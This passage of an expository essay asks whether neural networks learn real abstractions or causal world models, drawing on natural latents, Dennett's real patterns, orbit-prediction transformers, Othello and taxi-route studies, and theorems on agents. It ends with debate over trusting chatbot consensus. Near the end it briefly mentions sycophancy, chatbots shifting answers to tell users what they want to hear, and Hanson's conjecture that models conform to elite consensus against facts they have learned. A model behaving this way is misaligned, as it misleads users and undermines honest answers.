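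Ramidi and Scharp suggest another way for representations to gain meaning, using a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand instructions for a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could build representations of images, look for the mapping between images and words that preserves their structure, and so work out what the words refer to. This could work, but only because the camera connects the images to things around the octopus, which a second set of messages with the same structure would not do.

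Philosophers have not solved the disjunction problem for human brains either, so it is no reason to think that people represent the world more accurately than models do. But the problem does mean that similar kernels alone cannot show that models are right, because a representation can be accurate only if it is about something.

### Natural latents

The choice of events and time limits would matter less if some summaries of the world were best for almost any observer. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks some are. Under his Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, the physical world has compact summaries that are useful for prediction, these summaries correspond to the concepts people use, and many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

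Wentworth's formal tool is the natural latent. A latent is a variable that an observer infers instead of measuring directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as the left and right halves of a box of gas that has had time to settle. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, each part gives no further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
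- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The ideal gas is the standard example. Molecules collide so often that the details of their motion soon stop being useful for prediction, and what remains useful is the gas's energy, volume and number of particles. With the volume and number of particles fixed, the energy determines the temperature. Temperature meets both conditions, but a slightly cruder or more detailed summary does not:

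| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the gas is above 20°C | No: a very hot left half still predicts a very hot right half | Yes |
| Temperature, plus the position of one molecule on the left | Yes | No: the right half does not reveal the position |

Now suppose two observers assign the same probabilities to everything they can observe but explain it by different natural latents, Λ and Λ′. Wentworth's central theorem implies that each latent determines the other. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

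1. By redundancy, an observer can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so these two copies of Λ′ are independent as well.
3. The two copies are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Once Λ is known, Λ′ is therefore fixed.
4. The same argument with the latents swapped shows that Λ′ fixes Λ.

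One observer might use Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, but each could translate any natural latent the other had. This is the strongest formal case that some abstractions belong to the world. Unlike the PMI derivation, it does not depend on a particular training method or on the observers having similar kernels.

The theorem assumes that the observers agree about the probabilities of what they observe and divide the system into the same parts. It cannot help them recover a variable that leaves no trace in the data, such as temperature in the weather film. It also doesn't guarantee that a given system has a natural latent. Temperature in a gas meets the theorem's conditions unusually well, and researchers would have to find out whether "dog" or "democracy" comes close.

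### Does choosing a scale make an abstraction subjective?

Critics of these convergence hypotheses argue that even for an ideal gas, the supposedly natural variables depend on observers' choices that the physics does not dictate. Their main example is Boltzmann's entropy, which is based on the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count those, a method called coarse-graining. There is no correct cell size, so the entropy has no unique value.

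An example from Ramidi and Scharp suggests a test. A day at 10°C is twice as hot as a day at 5°C if one goes by the numbers, but on the Fahrenheit scale the same days are at 50 and 41 degrees. "Twice as hot" depends on the scale and "hotter" does not, so only "hotter" describes the weather objectively. The same test works for entropy. Suppose a gas expands until it has eight times as many possible arrangements. With the entropy measured as the logarithm of the number of cells, and unrealistically small numbers, the result is:

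| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cells | ln 1,000 = 6.91 | ln 8,000 = 8.99 | 2.08 |
| Cells half that size | ln 2,000 = 7.60 | ln 16,000 = 9.68 | 2.08 |

The critics are right that the entropy depends on the size of the cells, but its increase does not. Temperature doesn't depend on cell size either, because it depends only on how the entropy changes with energy. Observers could still group the arrangements so strangely that no useful law remained, but they cannot choose which groupings lead to simple, reliable laws.

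The critics have a better case about the direction of time. Entropy does not rise if one tracks the exact probabilities of every microscopic arrangement. It rises only after coarse-graining. The underlying laws also work equally well backwards, so to explain why entropy rises towards the future, physicists usually add the assumption that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. The behaviour of a gas therefore does not follow from its molecules alone, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive the right abstractions from the microscopic physics. But the behaviour is still not subjective, because observers did not determine how the universe began.

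The critics also note that a gas of molecules and a gas of light can have the same temperature, although no single microscopic property explains it in both. Neither mediation nor redundancy requires temperature to correspond to one kind of thing at the smallest scale, though the example is awkward for anyone who wants it to. Molecules and light in a closed box will settle at the same temperature whether or not anyone has a concept of temperature.

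#### Theories that hold at their own scale

Physics may not provide a single, unified description of reality. Sunlight makes bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool where the rippling surface focuses it. The ray theory of light predicts infinite brightness along these lines, while the wave theory predicts finite brightness and fine fringes that the ray theory cannot explain. The wave theory is supposed to reduce to the ray theory as the wavelength shrinks to zero, but near the bright lines the transition is not smooth. The critics describe similar problems between quantum and classical mechanics, and between Einstein's theory of gravity and Newton's. They conclude that a model trained on data from every scale might learn concepts that do not fit together.

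If they are right, a single final representation is unlikely, but the patches could still be accurate. For example, Newton used the tidal effect of gravity to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists still accept that explanation, although general relativity has replaced Newton's theory.

### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers an account of how something can be both real and relative to a scale. Suppose a picture of 900 dots shows five black bars on a white background, with some dots the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A message that describes the bars and lists the wrong dots can be shorter. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, an efficient list takes about 73 bits, and if 25 percent are wrong, it takes about 730. If half are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits,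 so describing the bars saves nothing.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find that description. Creatures with different senses might notice patterns that people miss, but those patterns would exist even if nobody noticed them. Martínez and a colleague later derived a related criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other information.

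Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Cells never move, but a group of five called a glider reproduces its shape one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so it seems to travel across the grid. Another group, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps.

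In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and other such groups, on a grid of about ten trillion cells. Anyone who wanted to predict its behavior could either calculate every cell at every step or work out a good move for White. The second method sometimes fails, for example when stray debris hits the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of calculation. An abstraction can depend on a scale without being subjective. Gliders and chess moves do not exist at the scale of single cells, but whether a glider reaches an eater does not depend on who is watching or what they call it.

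Dennett's test also applies to AI models, because loss measures description length. An ideal code uses −log₂ q bits to send an observation to which a model gives probability q. A model that predicts new data better than chance has therefore found a real pattern in that data, even if no other model represents it the same way.

Two observers can also find different real patterns in the same thing. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but must calculate more. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling either wrong. He borrows a similar example from biology: a bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater treats an area full of ants as a single supply of food.

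Two models could therefore both learn something real and still fail to converge. If they did converge, they would have found the same pattern among many, and their data, their tasks and the amount of computation required would all have influenced which one they found. A model of the cells in Dennett's chess computer and a model of its chess would have very different kernels, even though both were correct.

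## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

If two models can find different real patterns in the same thing, an accurate model may have found a pattern that is not the rule that produced the data. Astronomers used one such pattern, Ptolemy's Earth-centered model of the planets, for about 1,400 years.

### Epicycles

Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves westwards for several weeks. In the second century, Ptolemy of Alexandria reproduced this motion with a model in which Mars travelled round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger circle, the deferent. The Earth was at rest near the centre of the deferent.

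The scheme worked for a reason that Ptolemy did not know. Treat both planets' orbits as circles around the Sun, and let m(t) and e(t) be the positions of Mars and the Earth relative to it. Seen from the Earth, Mars lies in the direction of

m(t) − e(t).

The first term traces a circle 1.52 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, and each year the second traces one as wide as the Earth's orbit. Added together, the two circular motions form a deferent and an epicycle.

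If both circles in Ptolemy's model of Mars were ten times larger, Mars would still appear in the same direction every night. Observations of its direction therefore fix the ratio of the circles, 0.66, but not their size, so Ptolemy could predict where to look for Mars without knowing how far away it was. His model of the Moon also tracked its direction, but got its distance badly wrong. The model implied that the Moon came twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. The Moon would then sometimes look twice as wide, which it never does.

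Ptolemy also had no explanation for why his model of every planet included a circle with a one-year period. Each of these circles represented the Earth's own orbit. He could not have learned this from the accuracy of his predictions, because enough circles added together can trace almost any repeating path, even a square.

Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet:

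F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers comets, tides and falling apples, which do not appear in any table of planetary positions. A model that had learned it should therefore do well on related problems as well as on orbits.

### A model trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 109 million parameters. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the orbits were shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

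The researchers represented each solar system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could predict the next position the way a language model predicts the next word. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens, the individual items in these sequences.

The network predicted new orbits very well, with an R² (the share of the variation in position that its predictions explained) above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would already score above 0.99, which makes the network's R² less impressive. But one step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

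#### Testing what the network assumes

Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to pick. Vafa and colleagues used this bias to test for a world model, meaning an internal model of a domain's states and rules that supports more than next-step prediction. They fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on a small amount of data for a new task. If the network had organised orbits in terms of masses, distances and velocities, it should use those quantities to predict the answers missing from the data.

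In the broadest version, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on each planet's Newtonian state. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then asked for the force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They drew five samples from its answers and ran symbolic regression on each, which is a search for a short formula that fits. These are the formulas, where the true law is m₁m₂/r²:

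| Sample | Strength of the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. The test could be passed, because the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb that changed with the data.

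They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of the time, a planet's path of 450 points, with the force given at ten of them. They told the models that the numbers were positions of a planet but not that the outcomes were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the search again found wrong laws, although simpler ones. The training data certainly included Newton's law, so the test shows that the models failed to recognise where it applied.

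The orbit network soon became a popular example in arguments about language models. Strange Loop Canon's *Epicycles All The Way Down*, an essay on the limits of such models, compares their training to adding epicycles without ever arriving at the inverse-square law. The essay also quotes a caveat from two chatbots: the experiment shows only that ordinary next-token training did not produce the law, and the network might still be able to represent it. Two studies from 2026 support that caveat.

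### Did the test erase the law?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to examine. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the orbit experiment with the trained network frozen. It uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, fitted to predict the force. A probe this simple can compute little of the physics itself.

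They tested the results on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning evidently destroyed a good deal of information about force that the frozen network had contained. Internò and colleagues traced the loss to the network's deeper layers, where information about speed and distance faded but information about mass remained. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one Sun. It fits the five strange formulas less clearly, since Vafa and colleagues say they used varied star masses for that test.

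Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, the original networks predicted badly and the probe found almost no information about the gas's energy. Fine-tuning a whole network still raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

But finding the force in the frozen network is weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover expression in distance and mass, and an average error of 25 percent is large for a law of physics. A probe also shows only that the network contains the information, which it may never use. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning partly for this reason, since probes may be able to read several different descriptions of the state from the same network.

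### Getting Newton's law out of a transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of the test. They found three obstacles in the original design.

The first was the division of space into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the network must learn from data which bins are neighbours. Even after 20 billion tokens, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. On the network's internal map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without a planet's exact position, the network cannot calculate its distance from the Sun, let alone the force.

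Using ordinary continuous coordinates solves this, but small errors then build up as the network feeds its predictions back in. In one example, the planet ended up nowhere near its true orbit. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

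A network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but it still did not encode Newton's law. Its method was Keplerian, fitting a curve to the past positions and extending it.

The last change was to let the network see only two positions. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

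where a(t) is the planet's acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the bend caused by gravity. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse in the usual way, so the network has to calculate the bend. Linear probes showed the difference:

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
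| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This is strong evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn to calculate gravitational force from orbits. It also gives a comparison for Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91. Force was about as readable from a network that Liu and colleagues classed as Keplerian, although the two studies used different data.

The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's here. Liu and colleagues got the network to learn Newton's method by preventing it from using the more accurate one, and they knew to do so because Newton's equation needs only two recent positions.

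They also made the problem easier by keeping the Sun's mass the same throughout their data, so the network needed to learn the strength of the Sun's pull only once. If the stars had different masses, as in the original experiment, two positions would not determine the third, and a network would need at least one more position to tell a heavy star from a light one.

#### Other routes to a law

Researchers can instead build some of the physics into the network. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, contrasts the orbit transformer with a graph network that represents each body separately and calculates a force between each pair. Symbolic regression could recover Newton's law of gravitation from the graph network. Vafa and colleagues note that its designers had already imposed Newton's laws of motion, so it only had to find the formula for the force. The review warns that built-in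 assumptions that are too rigid can hide the effect researchers hope to discover.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network that learned to predict simulated orbits from positions and velocities. Its internal components oscillated at different frequencies, and plotting these against the size of the orbit on logarithmic scales gave a slope of −1.4991. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to its distance, gives −1.5. The match is close, but it comes from a single run, and the researchers knew which law to look for, again one of Kepler's.

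Language models can write down a law explicitly, which makes it easier to check. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), they run experiments in invented worlds and then state the rule in words and code. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world with gravity. It correctly reported that the force was proportional to 1/r, rather than Newton's 1/r². The model therefore did more than recite Newton's law, although 1/r is the textbook form of gravity in two dimensions. It also had an advantage over the orbit transformer because it could choose where to put the particles.

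### Earlier evidence from Othello and Manhattan

The dispute about orbits continued an older one about games and maps. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2022, researchers trained a GPT-style network on written lists of moves, without showing it a board. As Richens and Everitt (2024) recount in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, probes could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match, even if no real game could have reached that board. This showed that the network used the information to predict moves, which the probes alone could not have shown.

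This became the standard example of a world model that nobody had programmed, but other researchers later examined such a network and described how it worked as a bag of separate heuristics. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and each network's top choice was a legal move more than 99 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on small datasets in which every board had a random label, to see which boards the networks would confuse.

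On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. Another of the networks, fine-tuned to draw the whole board, often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to name a legal move. What they learned was still useful for judging which player had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch.

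In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The next turn the transformers predicted was almost always legal, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads.

A network with a wrong map of a city can still give good directions as long as the taxi stays on familiar routes. Detours reveal the map's errors, because the network then has to work out where the taxi is and find another way. Teoh and colleagues ran this test on a network trained with a new method. Besides predicting the next turn, the network had to predict its own next internal state from its current state and that turn. This encourages it to summarise the whole journey so far in its current state, as a driver can forget the route and remember only the current street corner.

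They trained every network on 91 million random routes, for six passes through the data instead of the single pass used in 2024. All of them then named a legal next turn 100 percent of the time. The other tests used new pairs of start and finish:

| What the network learned to predict | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Same continuation from the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next turn | 97.0% | 85% | 0.65 |
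| The next several turns | 98.1% | 95% | 0.64 |
| The next turn and internal state | 98.7% | 95% | 0.71 |
| (The true street map) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The last column shows how often a network gave the same directions to a destination after reaching the same corner by two different routes. For a driver with a correct map, the route already taken would not matter. The new method produced the most coherent map, with few, mostly local errors. But predicting several turns ahead handled detours equally well without improving the score in the last column, so success on detours does not require a fully coherent map either.

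### The same output from different insides

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed a general version of this worry, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They studied small networks that draw a picture by calculating the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For each Picbreeder network, they trained a second network in the usual way to reproduce its picture.

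The two networks drew practically the same image, such as a skull, but worked differently. In the bred network, changing one connection could open and close the skull's mouth while the rest stayed intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Its representation was fractured, meaning separate parts of the network handled what should have been one feature, such as left-right symmetry. It was also entangled, meaning features that should have been independent affected one another.

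Nobody could discover this fault by looking at the skulls, but it matters when someone wants to change the picture or when a network has to reuse what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same fault and that it could harm their ability to generalise and keep learning. This is a conjecture, since learning what other skulls look like helps a model trained on millions of pictures but not a network that draws only one.

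Agents that control simulated machines show a related gap between performance and understanding. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three well-known agent designs that include an explicit predictor of what will happen next, on tasks as simple as swinging up a pendulum. They ran each predictor ahead, giving it only the agent's actions, and compared its predicted states with the states the agent inferred as events happened.

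Some agents earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The problem was worst for agents that saw camera images, which often failed to work out velocities from them. To find out how one design, TD-MPC2, still succeeded, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predictor alone. Agents with accurate predictors did as well as before. Performance dropped sharply with the image-based predictors for the pendulum and for a pole balanced on a cart, so the other parts had been compensating for inaccurate predictions. In a version trained on 30 tasks, reward did not correlate significantly with prediction accuracy.

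### When success does require a causal model

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn how its world works to keep making good decisions when someone changes the environment.

A causal Bayesian network represents the environment as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, for example by setting it to 5 or adding 2 to it. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one.

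Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of such interventions. Then, by the theorem, the agent's decisions in almost all environments determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. The errors in that model shrink to zero as δ does.

A made-up example shows how decisions can reveal so much. Each day an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, and wins a point if it is right. Storms naturally occur with probability p. An experimenter who controls the weather announces that she will force a storm with probability q and otherwise leave things alone, so the chance of a storm becomes

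q + (1 − q)p.

Suppose an experimenter forces a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, in which case a storm occurs with probability p. The overall probability of a storm is then q + (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent switches from betting against a storm to betting on one when this reaches one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, the experimenter can work out from the bets alone that p is 0.2. If she holds the air pressure low and the agent switches at q = 0.167 instead, storms have a probability of 0.4 at low pressure, so pressure affects storms. If she pins the barometer's needle at "low" and the agent still switches at q = 0.375, the needle does not affect storms.

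#### Why accurate prediction is not enough

The theorem assumes much more than accuracy on the training distribution. On ordinary days, a low barometer needle may predict storms as well as low pressure does, so a model could reach the minimum loss by relying on the needle. It would then fail if someone moved the needle by hand. Richens and Everitt point out that the joint probabilities of two variables generally fit either direction of cause and effect. Even unlimited data from one distribution may therefore not be enough to determine the causal model, unless the researcher adds assumptions.

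The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. An AI system that only matched the doctor's accuracy on the old ward would not need to know this.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the causal model cannot be determined from the training data, no agent trained on them can meet the premise. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, just as a bet on the weather does not change it. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction. Agents that cope with only some interventions should have learned only part of the causal model.

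#### Agents with long-term goals

In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the agent does affect its environment, and the environment's rules stay the same while the goals vary. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another given state. Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

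√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one it can achieve more reliably. For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of this. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even partial information about these probabilities from its choices, however good they were. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also shows that even somewhat less general agents must have enough information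 to reconstruct the environment.

The 2025 theorem reaches a weaker conclusion than the 2024 one. It recovers the probability that each action leads to each state, but these probabilities may not determine what causes what among simultaneous events. Kepler's ellipses would give all these probabilities correctly in a world of undisturbed orbits, but would stop doing so if something struck a planet halfway round. A network that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would at first continue the old curve, while one that calculated the force from the last two positions would soon follow the new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that their force-based network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

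## Whether agreement among models is a reason to trust them over people

People who trust chatbots have noticed that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, built by rival companies, tend to give the same answer to a factual question, and that the answer is usually sensible. Few of them have examined the models' internal representations by comparing kernels or fitting probes. Several writers have argued from the agreement in answers that chatbots give the public a more objective picture of the world than people give one another.

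### The case for chatbots

In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews divides media into those that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge because it let Protestants spread their ideas on a scale that earlier heretics could not, and let readers compare texts and see the contradictions between them. Social media does the same by giving every user a different feed. American network television made views converge. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts.

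Matthews thinks chatbots are more like television. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Matthews attributes this agreement to similar training on very similar data, and adds that a chatbot responds to all users in much the same way until a user gives it a lot of context.

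In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the masses and that chatbots are moving it back, as Roper (2026) relates in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* One reason he gives is that companies hoping to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if their product produces falsehoods. He also thinks people take correction better from a chatbot than from an expert who may seem condescending.

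In Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains how AI models could come to give consensus answers. Pretraining gives high probability to answers that are common and consistent in the data. Companies then train the model towards the replies people prefer, which tends to narrow many plausible answers to one, and search tools add recent sources. Someone who doubts vaccines can scroll through Google results until one agrees with them, but a chatbot gives a single answer. Hausfather finds even Grok surprisingly accurate on climate change, vaccines and evolution, although xAI has tried to change its politics. He uses "consensus" to mean whatever the data and the later training make most likely, not a vote of experts.

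John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times goes furthest, with the central claim that chatbots' "underlying dynamics push them towards objective reality" (quoted in a hostile blog post, From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026)). He suggests that chatbots belong with radio and television, which gave experts and elites a near monopoly, in a 2026 column excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions and towards those of experts. They also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

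### Consensus and its critics

Burn-Murdoch simulated his nudges instead of observing them in real people. James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that language models played the users, half of them with opinions assigned from survey data, and discussed politics with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then took a weighted average of each user's first opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent). He based the weights on a study of persuasion, but Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade and does not support a general shift of 20 percent.

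An average of this kind brings people together whatever position the chatbot takes. Suppose two users start at 0 and 10 on a political scale, and the chatbot is at 4. The users end up at 0.8 and 8.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8. It would also shrink to 8 if the chatbot were at 0 or 10, even if its position made no sense.

The chatbots also pulled in different directions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. At most one of those positions can match reality, if political positions can match reality at all. From Arse to Elbow suggests that the chatbots may just drift towards a median opinion, and points out that some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right, in which case a medium that marginalises all fringe opinions will marginalise true ones.

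The result about conspiracy theories is more solid. Vaccines do not cause autism, and chatbots give the correct answer where many people are wrong. They are much more accurate on this question than the average post on X, but not more accurate than the epidemiologists, who looked for a link in large numbers of children and did not find one. Those studies are the reason to believe the answer, and more chatbots repeating it add no evidence.

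Matthews sees the danger in his own comparison, because the shared reality that television gave Americans was limited and slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in Alabama. A few years later Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble. Matthews is also unsure how far sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, will undo the effect by moving a chatbot's answers toward each user's own views.

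#### Pressure to conform

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that AI models are under strong pressure to conform to elite consensus, even though they have learned many facts that undermine it. He compares them to Winston, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, who ends up sincerely believing what the state tells him. People in a society with taboos can usually stay sane by avoiding taboo topics, but a chatbot has to give detailed opinions on nearly everything to people who might disapprove.

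Hanson gives no measurements, so this is a conjecture. If it is true, agreement between chatbots partly shows that their makers fear the same complaints. He suggests a way around the problem in *LLM-judged policy debates* on Overcoming Bias. Two debaters would take turns presenting expert findings about a policy to a chatbot, which would give a new verdict after each of three rounds. Hanson expects the last verdict to depend less on conventional wisdom and more on what experts know in detail. It might also depend on which debater was better at flattering the chatbot. An experiment would have to rule that out, for example by having the same debaters swap sides.

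#### Bias in the training objective

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that the problem starts earlier, with word prediction itself. He compares three statements that are statistically true in America today: nurses work in healthcare, nurses tend to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second merely happens to be true, and nobody minds if a model uses it. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who assumed that the women in dresses were nurses and the men in suits were something else would rightly cause offence.

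All three regularities help a model predict text in the same way, and the loss does not distinguish definitions from prejudices. Later training can change a model's answers to direct questions, but Resnik doubts that it changes the underlying representation, citing 2024 work in which models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly but still showed prejudice against African American dialect.

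Resnik says he mainly wants to provoke discussion, and his claim that such biases are unavoidable in current models is stronger than the nurse example can support. The example shows that a model can't separate fact from prejudice by prediction alone. It also gives us a reason to doubt that models are less biased than people just because they have no interests of their own. Models learned these biases from people, and rival models that learned from much the same people will probably agree about them.

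### Chatbots as interpreters of law

American lawyers have made the most practical proposal for trusting models over people. Judges often have to decide what an ordinary word means in a contract or statute, and in a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom consulted chatbots about the meaning of "landscaping". Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman have used language models to interpret contracts. Appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's opinion.

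In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein describe the advocates' reasoning before arguing against it. The advocates say that a language model draws on vastly more examples of how people use words than any judge could read, that an automated process can be objective where judges are fallible and biased, and that using a model is cheap.

Their first objection is that small changes to the question, the settings or the model can change the answer, often by enough to change who would win the case. A court would not accept a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions, however plausible the result, because repeating the survey would give a different result.

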